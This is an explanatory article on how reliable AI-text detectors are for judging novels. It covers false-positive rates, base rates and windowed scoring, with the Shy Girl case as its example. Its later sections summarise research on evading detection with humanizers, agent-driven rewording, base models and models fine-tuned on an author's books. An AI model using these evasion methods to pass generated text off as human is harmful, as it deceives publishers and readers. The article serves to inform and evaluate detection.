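The formula counts a lightly AI-assisted window the same as a fully AI-generated one, and a short window the same as a long one. The invented book below shows how much difference this can make.

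| Label | Windows | Average words per window | Total words |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 120 | 250 | 30,000 |
| AI-assisted | 75 | 250 | 18,750 |
| Human | 55 | 500 | 27,500 |
| All | 250 | 305 | 76,250 |

This book also scores 78%, but the detector labels only 48% of its windows AI-generated. All the flagged windows together hold 64% of the book's words, and the ones labeled AI-generated hold 39%. Because each label is an estimate, the 39% figure doesn't prove that AI wrote that share of the book.

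Pangram reports AI-generated and AI-assisted shares separately, so the 78% for *Shy Girl* may be a stricter measure than P. News reports described the 78% as the share Pangram flagged as AI-generated. A publisher that relies on a book score should ask which labels the score includes and whether it is a share of windows or of words. Pangram supplies the word count of each window, so the second question is easy to answer.

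A score of 78% does not mean there is a 78% chance that AI wrote the book. That chance depends on how often the detector makes mistakes and what share of manuscripts contain AI text, and the book score measures neither. A score of 10% could come from three chapters that the author almost certainly generated with a chatbot. The windows also aren't independent tests, because they usually come from one author, and a detector that misjudges that author's style in one window may well misjudge it throughout the book.

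An editor can learn more from where the flagged windows fall than from the total. According to Friedman, a Pangram report may show one chapter as entirely human and another as entirely AI, or alternate between the two from paragraph to paragraph. Whole flagged chapters would suggest that somebody generated them separately, whereas scattered flags are more consistent with revision. Either pattern lets an editor ask the author more specific questions than a single percentage would.

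An update to the detector can also change a book's score, even if the text stays the same. Masrour and colleagues note that, two days after releasing version 3.3, Pangram changed how it divides texts of more than 450 words. Version 4 followed in July, and Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues (2026) say in *Pangram 4 Technical Report* that it is better at finding where human writing switches to AI writing. Anyone who reports a score should therefore give the detector version, the date and the edition of the book.

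### What the software cannot detect

No score can identify who used AI or establish what the author knew, so the 78% can neither confirm nor refute Ballard's account.

EditLens helps somewhat to distinguish an AI-revised human draft from AI-generated text, but only when the revision was fairly light. A chatbot told to make a page more descriptive may rewrite nearly every sentence, and the more it rewrites, the more the page resembles text generated without a human draft.

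Pangram doesn't assess where a book's ideas came from. Desai and colleagues' sample included stories that people had written in their own words from a chatbot's ideas, and Pangram labelled 96% of them as human. Those labels were correct, because people wrote the prose. But a novelist could take an entire plot from a chatbot, write it up and pass the check, even though the Authors Guild would consider that a possible breach of contract.

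Other software now tries to identify AI writing from a text's ideas, such as its events and how they are organised, independently of the wording. Desai and colleagues found that IdeaLens, a detector trained to do this, was right 87% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was right 90% of the time. The documents averaged about 750 words, far shorter than a novel, and at those rates a publisher would misjudge at least one in ten documents.

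## How accurate are detectors, and what does a flag prove?

Researchers measure a detector's mistakes by testing it on texts whose origin they already know. For human writing, they can use work published before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, almost all of which was written by people. They produce the AI texts by prompting chatbots. The false positive rate is the share of human texts that the detector flags as AI, and the false negative rate is the share of AI texts that it misses. Both rates vary with the kind of writing, its length and the version of the detector, so a rate measured on student essays may not hold for novels.

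### Tests on fiction

The usual starting point is *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, an audit by Jabarian and Imas (2025) at the University of Chicago. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020. Of these, 1,000 were excerpts from English novels published before 2000, with an average length of 967 words. The rest were news articles, blog posts, résumés, and product and restaurant reviews. For each passage, four chatbots wrote a version with similar content and length. They then ran all the human and AI passages through Pangram, GPTZero, Originality and RoBERTa, an older open-source detector.

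On the novels, Pangram flagged none of the human excerpts and missed none of the AI ones. GPTZero flagged 0.45% of the human excerpts and missed up to 3.2% of the AI ones, depending on the chatbot. Originality flagged 0.25% and missed up to 0.6%. RoBERTa flagged 53% of the human excerpts, which makes it useless for this purpose.

These results are a best case. A detector returns a score, and the user decides how high it must be before a text counts as AI. For each genre, Jabarian and Imas chose the cut-off that best separated the human and AI texts in their own collection. An editor can't do that without already knowing which texts are AI-written. When the researchers used a fixed cut-off of 0.5 for every genre, Pangram still flagged no human passages, but it missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the AI ones. Originality missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4.

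The choice of novels may also have helped the detectors. The excerpts came from Project Gutenberg, a free online library of mostly old, out-of-copyright books. Any company can train its detector on these books, and their prose differs from that of a new thriller or romance.

Epoch AI, a research group, used more recent writing. It took 495 human-written passages of about 500 words each from 99 authors, split evenly between fiction, blogs and scientific papers, all published before 2022. It also had three chatbots write on matching topics from a short prompt. It tested the detector versions available in June 2026. The table compares the two tests' results for fiction, using the Chicago researchers' tuned cut-offs.

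| Detector | Old novels: human text flagged | Old novels: AI text missed | Recent fiction: human text flagged | Recent fiction: AI text missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPTZero | 0.45% | 0–3.2% | 0% | 1% |
| Originality | 0.25% | 0–0.6% | 10% | 1% |

Originality wrongly flagged 16 of the 165 human fiction passages, after flagging almost none of the old novels a year earlier. The software version and the cut-off had both changed, so the age of the prose may not fully explain the difference. But a publisher that had picked Originality for its results on old novels could have wrongly suspected about a tenth of the human fiction it tested.

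Epoch AI also gave the chatbots five passages by a real author and asked for something new in the same style. Pangram missed a quarter of the imitations of scientific writing. Of the 99 fiction imitations, Pangram missed one, GPTZero two and Originality five. Because the sample was small, Pangram's true miss rate on fiction imitations could be as high as about 5%.

Neither test used whole books. The nearest thing is a home experiment by someone who runs a small online community for romance readers, described in the blog post *Scanning for Pangram errors*. They bought old printed books that had no digital edition and scanned 45 of them to check whether Pangram recognises human writing or has simply memorised the books it trained on. Pangram divided the 2.9 million scanned words into 8,029 windows averaging 359 words, and labelled four windows as AI-generated or AI-assisted. All four contained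 text that the scanning software, itself an AI system, had made up, such as a table in Chinese on a blank page.

The experiment is informal, but it partly answers the worry about memorised classics. It also shows why a publisher should look at the flagged passage before blaming the author.

### Where "1 in 10,000" comes from

Pangram is best known for the claim that it wrongly flags only about one human text in 10,000. The figure comes from the company's own tests, which co-founder Bradley Emi described in *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* (March 2025). The company set aside large collections of text from before ChatGPT, kept them out of training and counted how many the detector flagged. Emi stressed that the rate depends on the type of writing. It was 0.003% for books (about 1 in 33,000), 0.009% for short stories, 0.05% for poems and 0.23% for recipes. The rates were higher for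 poems and recipes because they tend to be short and often lack complete sentences.

For a later version, Pangram 3.3, Masrour and colleagues reported a false-positive rate of 0.01% on 10,495 long pieces of English creative writing, or one mistake. The same version missed 0.23% of nearly 42,000 AI-written creative texts. For Pangram 4, the company advertises one false positive in 24,000 documents, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*. That rate comes from a million samples of English web text, according to *Pangram 4 review* on the blog of eesel AI, another software company, so it is not a rate for fiction.

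Most outside tests are too small to check Pangram's claimed false positive rate of 1 in 10,000. As a rule of thumb, if a detector makes no mistakes on n human texts, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Zero errors on the 1,000 novel excerpts therefore rules out only rates above about 0.3%, which is 30 times Pangram's claim. *Synthetic Sources* (2026) found no false positives from Pangram or GPTZero in 200 human texts, which rules out only rates above about 1.5%. The blog post *Pangram is good* (2026) reports one false positive in 800. That rate is higher than Pangram claims, but a detector with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 would make at least one mistake in a sample that size about 8% of the time.

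Two larger samples come closer. Desai and colleagues, one of whom works at Pangram, ran version 4.1 on 9,687 English texts written by people, some of them fiction, and it flagged none. That is consistent with any rate below about 1 in 3,200. The best outside check is *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which tested Pangram 4 on the opening text, up to 750 words, of 20,100 web pages collected before 2022. Pangram flagged two, or about 1 in 10,000, but with so few errors the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 80,000.

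*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) points to a higher rate. It covers nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme, each with about five essays of 250 to 500 words. Three of the six application rounds closed before applicants could have made much use of ChatGPT. In those rounds, Pangram 3.1 labelled at least one essay as AI for 0.3% of applicants, and GPTZero did so for 0.8%, even counting only its high-confidence results. At about five essays per applicant, Pangram's figure means that it wrongly flagged at least 1 essay in 1,700. That is still rare, but it is about six times the advertised rate. Pangram 3.1 was the current version when Spero tested *Shy Girl*.

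Isley and colleagues also found that the false-positive rate depends heavily on what counts as a flag. When they included "mixed" labels and lower-confidence results, GPTZero's rate per essay rose about tenfold. Pangram's was also much higher with "mixed" labels included. A publisher that treats any sign of AI assistance as a flag should expect a higher false-positive rate than the headline figures.

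Formatting can also affect a detector's label. The researchers had converted the essays from scanned files, and removing leftover headers and essay questions changed the label for 1,015 of them. In 865 of those cases, the label changed from AI to something else.

Detectors miss AI text more often than they flag human text. Pangram's developers chose this trade-off. Emi says the software is penalised much more heavily during training for misjudging a human text than for misjudging an AI one. Visokay and colleagues' figures imply that Pangram 4 missed about 13% of the AI texts in RAID, a public collection written mostly by chatbots from around 2023. Masrour and colleagues reported that version 3.3 missed less than 1% of a random sample from the same collection. The published figures don't show why the two rates differ. Texts that combine human and AI writing are even harder to detect. NPR's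 *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes a journal study of academic papers in which Pangram, the most consistent of four detectors, recognised 37 of 40 such texts.

### Non-native writers

The best-known evidence of unfair detection is a 2023 paper by Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford, *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. They ran several detectors on essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The detectors flagged 61% of the essays, according to a summary in the newsletter post *AI Detection*. Many detectors at the time measured perplexity, which is how hard a text is to predict. People writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary and more common phrases, which makes their text easier to predict and therefore more like a chatbot's.

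Newer detectors do much better. Masrour and colleagues reported that Pangram 3.3 labelled all 91 of Liang's essays as human. This is weak evidence because the essays have been public for years, and Pangram itself warns in its documentation that companies can easily train on public benchmarks. The admissions essays are a better test because they were private. Isley and colleagues found no sign that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants, or those who had taken an English test, more often than others. But applicants to a competitive American master's programme probably write better English than many of the students in the 2023 study.

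Neither result covers novelists writing in a second language. An author who drafts in another language and translates the draft with software raises a different problem, because a machine did choose the English words. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* notes that Pangram's documentation for version 4.1 lists AI translations among the material the detector isn't designed to judge. Publishers who consider translated books need to decide what they count as AI-generated before they run any check.

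### Writers who say the detector was wrong

Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, sent a prospective client a writing sample for a job on a book proposal. The client replied that several detectors had flagged the sample as machine-generated. McGraw told NPR that she had written it all herself. The client confirmed the screening but said she chose another writer for experience and fit. McGraw believes the result cost her the job, and now avoids em dashes and certain words so that her work looks less like AI. The Authors Guild's *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted* also reports that some writers have changed their style for this reason.

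The science writer Janelle Shane has a stronger case, because her text is too old to have come from a chatbot. In late 2022 she tested passages from her 2019 book about AI, and one detector reported 98.7% confidence that a machine had written one of them. NPR suggests that the model behind the detector may have been trained on her book, the same problem that makes the US Constitution look like AI. So we can infer little from her case about how newer detectors would judge an unpublished manuscript.

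In Search Engine Journal's *The AI Detection False Economy*, a writer who normally works with AI describes writing one article without it and getting sharply different verdicts from several detectors. One rated the article 100% AI. Detectors vary widely, which makes such results less surprising. *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors* (Alshammari and Rao, 2025) compared six of them on short answers, 49 by people and 49 by the chatbot DeepSeek. Copyleaks and QuillBot scored all the human answers as fully human, while Content Detector AI rated them only 55% human on average. AI Text Classifier gave DeepSeek's answers an average AI score of just 3%. Patrick Juola's claim that detection "simply doesn't work" fairly describes some of these products.

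Such cases prove that false positives happen, but not how often. To calculate a rate, you need to know how many human texts the detector checked and how many it wrongly flagged, and writers whose work passes have no reason to call a reporter. Even a very accurate detector will produce some of these stories. According to The Decoder, Pangram had 120,000 monthly users in June 2026. If each checked one human text a month and the detector wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000, that would mean 12 false positives a month. A much worse detector with fewer users could produce the same number. Reporters also can't usually verify that a writer didn't use AI, unless the text is as old as Shane's.

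### How common is AI text in self-published books?

Whether an editor should believe a flag also depends on how common AI-written books are. The most detailed estimate comes from the July 2026 study of self-published fiction by Chakrabarty and colleagues. They took genre e-books released between January 2023 and March 2026 and excluded those that had never ranked among Amazon's top 1.5 million. They then drew a random sample of 15,000 from the rest, balanced by genre and release date, of which 14,419 had usable sales data. They bought the full texts or got them from authors and libraries. None of the books disclosed whether it contained AI text.

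The study found "substantial AI text", meaning a score above 25%, in 20% of the books. Another 17% had "light AI text", and 63% had no flagged windows. The 20% figure depends moderately on the threshold, since about 25% of the books scored above 10% and 15% scored above 50%.

Changing the threshold doesn't test the detector, though. The study relied entirely on Pangram to decide which books contained AI text, and had no independent record of how the books were written. If Pangram often mistook formulaic romance for AI, the estimate would be too high. That's unlikely because books with substantial AI text rose from almost none of the sample's sales in early 2023 to about 20% by spring 2026. If Pangram were mistaking the conventions of genre fiction for AI, it would have flagged many of the earlier books too.

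The 20% figure would also change little with a fairly large amount of detector error. If Pangram caught only 90% of the books with substantial AI text and wrongly put 1% of the others in that group, the true share would be (0.20 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or about 21%. But the score also counts AI-edited windows, so the figure doesn't mean that machines wrote a fifth of these novels.

AI text is probably less common in the manuscripts agents send to publishers than in the study's sample, where a fifth of books contained it, but nobody has measured this. Anyone can upload a book to Amazon at almost no cost, and producing many books quickly can be profitable. Some authors in the study released dozens a year. Selling a novel through an agent takes months of work on one manuscript, and the agent has to like it first. About 60% of the sample was romance, while agents also sell literary fiction,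 history and memoir. The study also doesn't show how common AI text is in the unsolicited manuscripts that agents receive.

The study is more relevant to a publisher that buys books from Amazon's bestseller lists, as Wildfire did with *Shy Girl*. Among the 5% of books with the highest early sales, about 10% had substantial AI text. An editor who bought from those lists without checking for AI text would eventually buy one of these books.

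### How many flags would be right?

A false-positive rate of 1% doesn't mean that a flagged manuscript has a 99% chance of containing AI text. It means that the detector flags 1% of human manuscripts. The two are easy to confuse, and the author of *Scanning for Pangram errors* does so, describing Pangram's claim as a one-in-10,000 chance that a person wrote a flagged text. To get from one to the other, a publisher needs the base rate, which is the share of all manuscripts received that contain AI-generated text:

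share of flags that are right = (c × b) / (c × b + f × (1 − b))

Here b is the base rate, c is the share of AI books the detector catches, and f is its false-positive rate.

Suppose a publisher receives 1,000 manuscripts, and 50 of them (5%) contain AI-generated text. A detector that catches 90% of those flags 45. If it also flags 1% of the 950 human-written manuscripts, that adds 9.5 false positives on average, so about 83% of its flags are correct (45 of 54.5). The table shows how that percentage changes with a different base rate or false-positive rate.

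| Base rate | False-positive rate | AI books flagged | Human books flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 45 | 9.5 | 83% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 4.5 | 9.95 | 31% |
| 5% | 0.01% | 45 | 0.095 | 99.8% |
| 0.5% | 0.01% | 4.5 | 0.0995 | 98% |

The detector in the second row is just as accurate as in the first, but AI books are so rare that most flags fall on innocent authors. With a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the base rate hardly matters. The difference between 99% and 99.99% accuracy on human writing is therefore very important to a publisher. Screening every submission with the weaker detector would be unfair if few contained AI text.

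A flag is more likely to be right if an editor only tests manuscripts that already look suspicious, because AI text should be more common among those. But if an author naturally writes in the balanced, adjective-heavy way that people associate with chatbots, both the editor and the software may react to that style, and the flag then adds less evidence than it seems to.

None of this helps with the AI books that pass. In the first and third rows, the detector misses five of the 50 AI books, and the publisher has no way to know which ones.

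### Why a whole book is better evidence than a page

Detectors are less reliable on short passages. In the Chicago audit, Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of human passages under 50 words, depending on the genre, but none of the novel excerpts. An editor who checks only a suspicious paragraph is using the software where it is weakest. Cost makes this tempting, since Pangram 4's developer interface costs five cents per 100 words, or $40 for an 80,000-word novel.

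A novel provides hundreds of windows, which has two opposite effects. Imagine a human book of 300 windows and a detector that wrongly flags 1 window in 10,000. If the errors are independent, so that one mistake doesn't make another more likely, the chance of at least one false flag is:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)³⁰⁰ ≈ 3%

Among 1,000 such human-written novels, about 30 would therefore contain a flagged window. A rule that rejected any book with a flag would wrongly reject human-written novels far more often than 1 in 10,000. But the chance of one scoring near 78% would be practically zero, because the detector would have to make 234 separate mistakes in the same book. The probability of that has more than 800 zeros after the decimal point.

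The same reasoning makes one result on self-published books less certain. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite an average false-positive rate of 0.04% for Pangram 3.3, measured on whole test documents. If that rate applied to each window, about 11% of human novels with 300 windows would have at least one false flag and so count as having "light AI text". So some of the 17% of books in that group may be entirely human-written. The 20% figure for books with substantial AI text is much more certain, because one or two false flags can't push a book above 25%.

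But errors in a book are unlikely to be independent, because all 300 windows usually share one author's style. Visokay and colleagues ran a free, less accurate detector released by Pangram on web pages from before 2022, and found that its false positives clustered on particular websites, probably because it reacted to their page templates. An author's style could have a similar effect.

Emi and colleagues explain that version 3.1 of Pangram's software combines neighbouring windows with similar results and removes outliers. This should remove many isolated mistakes, but it also means that 234 flagged windows are not 234 separate pieces of evidence.

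The scanned books can't show how strong this effect is. If Pangram made 1 error in every 10,000 windows, we would expect less than one error in 8,029 windows, so finding none was quite likely. And if the errors come from an author's style, the relevant sample size is 45 books rather than 8,029 windows. Even with no errors in 45 books, Pangram could still misjudge up to about 6% of books.

Even if all the false flags fall on a few authors, the share of human books that can score 78% or more is limited. Each such book has at least 78% of its windows wrongly flagged. If the average across all human books is 0.01% of windows, these books can make up at most 0.0001 / 0.78 of the total, or about 1 in 7,800. This holds however strongly the errors are linked, provided the books have similar numbers of windows.

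For the publisher with 1,000 manuscripts, 5% of them AI-written, that would mean about 0.12 human-written books with such a score. If 45 AI-written books scored that high, more than 99% of the books with that score would be AI-written. Even if only 0.5% of the manuscripts were AI-written, the figure would be about 97%.

The limit depends on the detector's error rate. Originality wrongly flagged about 10% of the recent fiction passages in Epoch AI's test. At that rate, up to one in eight human novels could score 78% in the same worst case. Pangram's error rate could also be higher for an unusual kind of fiction than for the writing people have tested it on. A high Pangram score across a whole novel is strong evidence that the text contains AI-generated wording, but the same score from a weaker detector may not be.

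If an author says the detector mistook their natural style for AI writing, an editor can run it on work the author published before 2022. If the author is right, the detector should flag that work too. If Pangram labels it human, the explanation becomes much harder to believe, although a writer's style can change. A first-time novelist may have no earlier work to test.

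## Can an author hide AI use by rewriting?

Most of the AI text in those tests was undisguised, but the anonymous Big Five editor was worried about authors who hide their use of AI. Rewriting is the obvious way to hide it, and how well that works depends on who or what does the rewriting. An author can touch up a chatbot's draft, put it through rewriting software, or rewrite all of it by hand. An author can also generate the text with a model trained on one writer's books.

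### Light editing

There is little evidence on whether light editing can hide AI use. Antonio Bricio reversed Originality's verdict on a chapter by deleting a few sentences, but he says he wrote the chapter himself. If so, his edits removed a false positive, and his case is weak evidence about hiding AI text.

A novel's length also makes AI use harder to hide with light edits, which might get a generated page or two past a good detector but probably not a whole book. Suppose a book has 300 windows of 250 words each and the detector flags 234 of them, for a score of 78%. To lower the score to 25%, the author would have to change the label of 159 windows, which contain about 40,000 words. An editor could still read the 75 windows that remained flagged.

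### Paraphrasers and humanizers

Software can reword a whole manuscript quickly. A paraphraser restates a text in different words, and a humanizer is a similar tool sold to make detectors classify AI text as human. In March 2025, Alshammari and Rao tested both on 49 short answers written by DeepSeek. The table shows the average AI score that three detectors gave the answers.

| Detector | Unaltered | Paraphrased | Humanized |
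|---|---|---|---|
| Copyleaks | 99.7% | 81% | 71% |
| QuillBot | 95% | 84% | 58% |
| GPTZero | 94% | 82% | 52% |

Ordinary paraphrasing had a limited effect on the detectors' scores, while the humanizer cut GPTZero's average score by almost half. These averages don't show how many answers each detector missed. The sample was small, and the companies have since updated their software.

Pangram's maker audited 19 paraphrasers and humanizers in January 2025 and concluded that its detector could still identify AI text after these tools had rewritten it. It also reported that the more fluent a tool's output was, the more likely the detector was to catch it. If that were always true, an author could not use these tools to produce a novel that was both readable and undetected.

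Outside tests from 2026 are less reassuring. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), a commercial humanizer lowered Pangram's average score for texts from 2023 to 2025 to between 0.03 and 0.04, on a scale from 0 to 1. The correlation between Pangram's and GPTZero's scores for these texts also fell, from 0.74 to 0.19, so an editor who ran both might get conflicting answers. The texts averaged about 180 words before rewriting, which is shorter than many of the windows in a novel. The rewritten versions were about a quarter longer and had fewer long words and a less varied vocabulary.

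Nikhil Garg had described authors testing and editing a text until it passes a detector. *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) automated that process, using an AI agent to look for ways to reword AI-written scientific abstracts so that they would pass. Pangram caught 96% of the ordinary AI abstracts but only 27% of the reworded ones. The researchers checked that the reworded abstracts generally kept the content of the originals and were of similar length. So at least in scientific writing, AI text doesn't have to be garbled to evade detection.

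The company has since released Pangram 4, which Glickenhaus and colleagues describe as harder to evade. In September, however, *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection* (Dhingra and Pruthi, 2026) reported a method that cut Pangram's detection rate from 77% to 24%.

None of these experiments used a whole novel, but they suggest that estimates of AI use in self-published fiction may be too low. Chakrabarty and colleagues used Pangram 3.3 and found substantial AI text in 20% of the novels they sampled. They would have counted a book as human if its AI text was disguised well enough to evade the detector.

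### Imitating one writer

An author might instead ask a chatbot to rewrite the text in another writer's style. *Who Can You Hide Behind?* (Ameen, Rafat and Islam, November 2026) tested this on QuillBot's detector. Google's Gemini rewrote 991 AI-written answers to everyday questions, each time in the style of one of 55 named writers. The detector's median score fell from 100% to 0%, and its average score fell from 68% to 11%.

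The results varied greatly with the writer imitated. QuillBot rated every rewrite in the style of the novelist Haruki Murakami 0% AI, but rewrites in the style of the essayist Maria Popova averaged 74%. Ameen and colleagues suggest that the detector may treat measured, explanatory prose as AI whoever wrote it, but they didn't test this.

The experiment can't show that imitation caused the drop, because it had no comparison group of answers that Gemini rewrote without a style to imitate. The rewrites were also about four times as long as the originals, and some reused phrases from the writer's sample. Rewrites that took more than a fifth of their five-word sequences from the sample had an average score of 1.5%. Those with little copying averaged 15%, so copying doesn't explain the whole drop.

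Pangram has done much better against this kind of imitation, missing only one of the 99 fiction passages in Epoch AI's June 2026 test. An author who asks a chatbot to write in a favourite novelist's style may fool QuillBot, but probably not Pangram.

Training a model on the novelist's books avoids detection far more effectively than prompting a chatbot to imitate them. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared the two approaches. The researchers gave three leading chatbots 20 excerpts by an award-winning author, a description of the author's style and an outline of the passage to write. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they continued its training on chosen texts, using a separate copy for the complete works of each of 30 living authors. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted chatbots' passages, but only 3% of the fine-tuned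 models' passages.

The 30 fine-tuned models wrote only one excerpt each, of up to 450 words, so the 3% is about one excerpt out of 30. With so few excerpts, the true rate could be as high as about 17%, still far below 97%. The experiment also used a 2025 version of Pangram, and later versions may do better.

For publishers, the most important difference is that fine-tuning removed many of the habits that detectors pick up. Clichés helped explain why readers disliked the more detectable excerpts from prompted chatbots, but they explained almost none of readers' choices once the models were fine-tuned. Fine-tuning a model and generating enough raw text for a 100,000-word manuscript cost a median of $81 per author, not counting the human work of turning that text into a coherent book.

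Josh Bernoff's prediction that a chatbot given his four million words would sound like him therefore looks reasonable, at least for short passages. A novelist with a long backlist has the most material for training such a model, and is also the author an editor is most likely to trust. Comparing a new manuscript with the novelist's earlier books would do little to reveal AI use, because the model would have learned from those books. A first-time author would have to train a model on somebody else's work.

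### Does the plot still give AI fiction away?

All these methods change a text's wording. In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI fiction can be recognised from its storytelling instead. They took 10,272 short stories from published books and had a chatbot write a prompt that could have led to each one. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then wrote stories from the same prompts. The stories averaged nearly 5,000 words.

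One of the five models, Gemini 3 Flash, also answered 304 questions about every human and AI story, such as how often the plot jumps in time. The researchers excluded the 47 questions about style and trained a classifier on the answers to the other 257. It separated human stories from AI ones with a macro-F1 score of 93.2%. Macro-F1 combines how many stories of each kind the classifier finds with how often its labels are right, and gives both kinds equal weight.

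The AI stories were tidier than the human ones. Their narrators explained the theme 77% of the time, compared with 52% for human stories, and 79% had no subplots, compared with 57%. The human stories had more flashbacks and more protagonists who made morally ambiguous choices.

To test whether rewording would hide these patterns, Russell and colleagues had Gemini remove clichés, overwrought description and other typical AI phrasing from 278 of its own stories. The classifier's score fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%. This result is encouraging, but a large drop would have been surprising because the edits weren't meant to change the plot. Cutting scenes, adding a subplot or reordering the chapters would be a harder test for the classifier.

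StoryScope could complement a wording detector if an author uses a fine-tuned model. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained their model to write passages from descriptions of what happened in them. That teaches a model how a novelist writes, but not necessarily how to plot a novel. If the author got the plot from an ordinary chatbot, the book might still contain the patterns that StoryScope measures. If the author supplied the plot, those patterns could be absent even though a model wrote every sentence.

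StoryScope makes too many mistakes for a publisher to base an accusation on it. When the classifier also had to name the model, it attributed 46 of 1,377 human stories to one chatbot, Kimi. Those errors alone give a false positive rate of over 3%, or about 32 innocent authors for every 950 human manuscripts. The test also compared published human stories with unrevised AI stories. Many unpublished human novels have simple plots and narrators who explain too much, so the rate could be higher among real submissions.

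### New models against new detectors

Patrick Juola compared AI detection to antibiotic resistance, and Mor Naaman expected the problem to get worse. The release of GPT-5.4 is a useful test of both ideas. It came on 5 March 2026, two weeks before Hachette withdrew *Shy Girl*.

Ren and colleagues found that Pangram labelled only 34% of scientific abstracts by GPT-5.4, then a new model, as AI-generated or AI-assisted, though it labelled nearly all of those by older models correctly. Pangram reported catching 99.5% of GPT-5.4's writing in its own test at the time. The length of the texts or the prompts used to produce them may explain the difference. In May, an updated version of Pangram did much better on the same kind of abstract. The company's model card for version 3.3, Pangram (2026), also lists better detection of GPT-5.4, Claude 4.7 and humanized text.

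Pangram could also detect writing by the next group of models, at least in ordinary fiction. In Epoch AI's June test, it caught every passage that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote from a short prompt.

Juola's comparison is more accurate than his verdict that detection "simply doesn't work". A new model can produce text that an existing detector misses, but an update can then restore much of the detection rate, which took about two months for GPT-5.4. Naaman's forecast has not come true for undisguised text, because the best detectors haven't become steadily worse with each new model.

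Publishers also have the advantage of time, which Juola's comparison leaves out. An author can adjust a manuscript until it passes today's detector, but can't change the original file after submitting it. A novel spends months in editing, and the publisher can retest that file whenever the software improves. If an update exposes a book that passed earlier, the publisher may already have signed a contract and paid an advance, but it would still find out before the book reached the shops.

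Deliberate evasion is harder for detectors to keep up with. Ren and colleagues simulated three rounds of it. In each round, they retrained a detector on the latest disguised text, and an AI agent then looked for a new way to evade it. The agent needed more attempts each time, but in the last round the detector still caught only 49% of the AI text.

A detector that also learns from the unlabelled texts it is asked to judge did better, catching 99% of the AI text in the last round. The idea is that people who use the same model or humanizer leave similar traces, which may be invisible in one text but stand out across a batch. A publisher or agency with many submissions might benefit from the same approach. It would help less against a novelist with a privately trained model, because no other manuscript would share that model's traces.

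The detectors' examples of human writing are also becoming outdated, because developers rely on text from before ChatGPT and people's writing changes. To estimate the effect, the researchers trained a small detector on scientific abstracts from 2010 and tested it on sentences from later years. It wrongly flagged 14% of human sentences from 2010 and 27% of those from 2020. Pangram has far more training data, and its estimates for recent abstracts showed no sign of this problem. But if novelists' prose continues to change, perhaps because they read more AI text, detectors could wrongly flag more of it. Naaman may prove right for this reason, even if developers keep up with every new chatbot.

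### Is there a limit to what any detector can do?

A detector can only catch up if AI text remains different from human text. In *Can AI-Generated Text Be Reliably Detected?* (2023), Vinu Sankar Sadasivan and colleagues calculated how well the best possible detector could do for a given amount of difference:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. TV, or total variation distance, measures how much the two kinds of text differ. It is 0 if they are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap.

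The bound follows from the definition of TV. For any detector, the share of AI texts it flags can exceed the share of human texts it flags by at most TV. If TV is 0.2 and the detector flags 1% of human texts, it can flag at most 21% of AI texts. Applying this limit at every false positive rate gives the formula, which puts the ceiling at 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02, or 0.68, when TV is 0.2.

People disagree mainly about how small TV is and whether it will shrink as models improve, rather than about the mathematics. Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that small differences add up when a detector has more text. The amount of text required grows roughly in proportion to 1/TV², so halving TV roughly quadruples it.

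Even a poor detector can judge a whole novel accurately if it tests many windows of text and its errors are independent. Suppose it flags 60% of AI windows and 40% of human ones, so it is right about a single window only 60% of the time. In a novel of 300 windows, it would flag about 180 if AI wrote the book and about 120 if a person did. With independent errors, the count would usually fall within eight or nine windows of those averages, and a cut-off of 150 would misjudge fewer than one book in 1,000.

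But the windows of a novel aren't independent. Suppose a detector flags 40% of human windows because 40% of human authors write in a style that it always flags. Checking the other 299 windows would then add nothing to checking the first, and the detector would still wrongly flag 40% of human authors. Real detectors fall somewhere between this case and full independence. More text also can't help if rewriting has completely removed the difference between AI and human writing, and an author who generates only two chapters leaves much less AI text to find.

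Even when a difference exists, the publisher's software may be unable to use it. Pangram acknowledged that the version of its detector before 3.3 sometimes labelled the later parts of AI texts over 2,000 words as human.

Current detectors don't seem close to the mathematical limit. Ren and colleagues use a related formula, in which accuracy on an equal mix of human and AI text can't exceed (1 + TV)/2. In the last round of their simulation, the detector that learned from submissions was right about 94% of the time, weighting human and AI text equally, which requires a TV of at least about 0.89. So the disguised abstracts were still very different from human ones, and the detectors that missed them hadn't learned those differences. This may not hold for a model trained on one novelist, because its output may be much closer to the novelist's own writing.

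### When does a rewritten text become the author's own?

An author who thoroughly rewrites an AI draft by hand will probably pass, but then the "human" label may be correct. In the test by Desai and colleagues, Pangram labeled as human nearly all the stories that people had written from a chatbot's ideas. Someone who rewrites a finished draft sentence by sentence, though, may keep more of the chatbot's phrasing. Rewriting a whole novel by hand also takes enough work to remove much of the reason for using AI.

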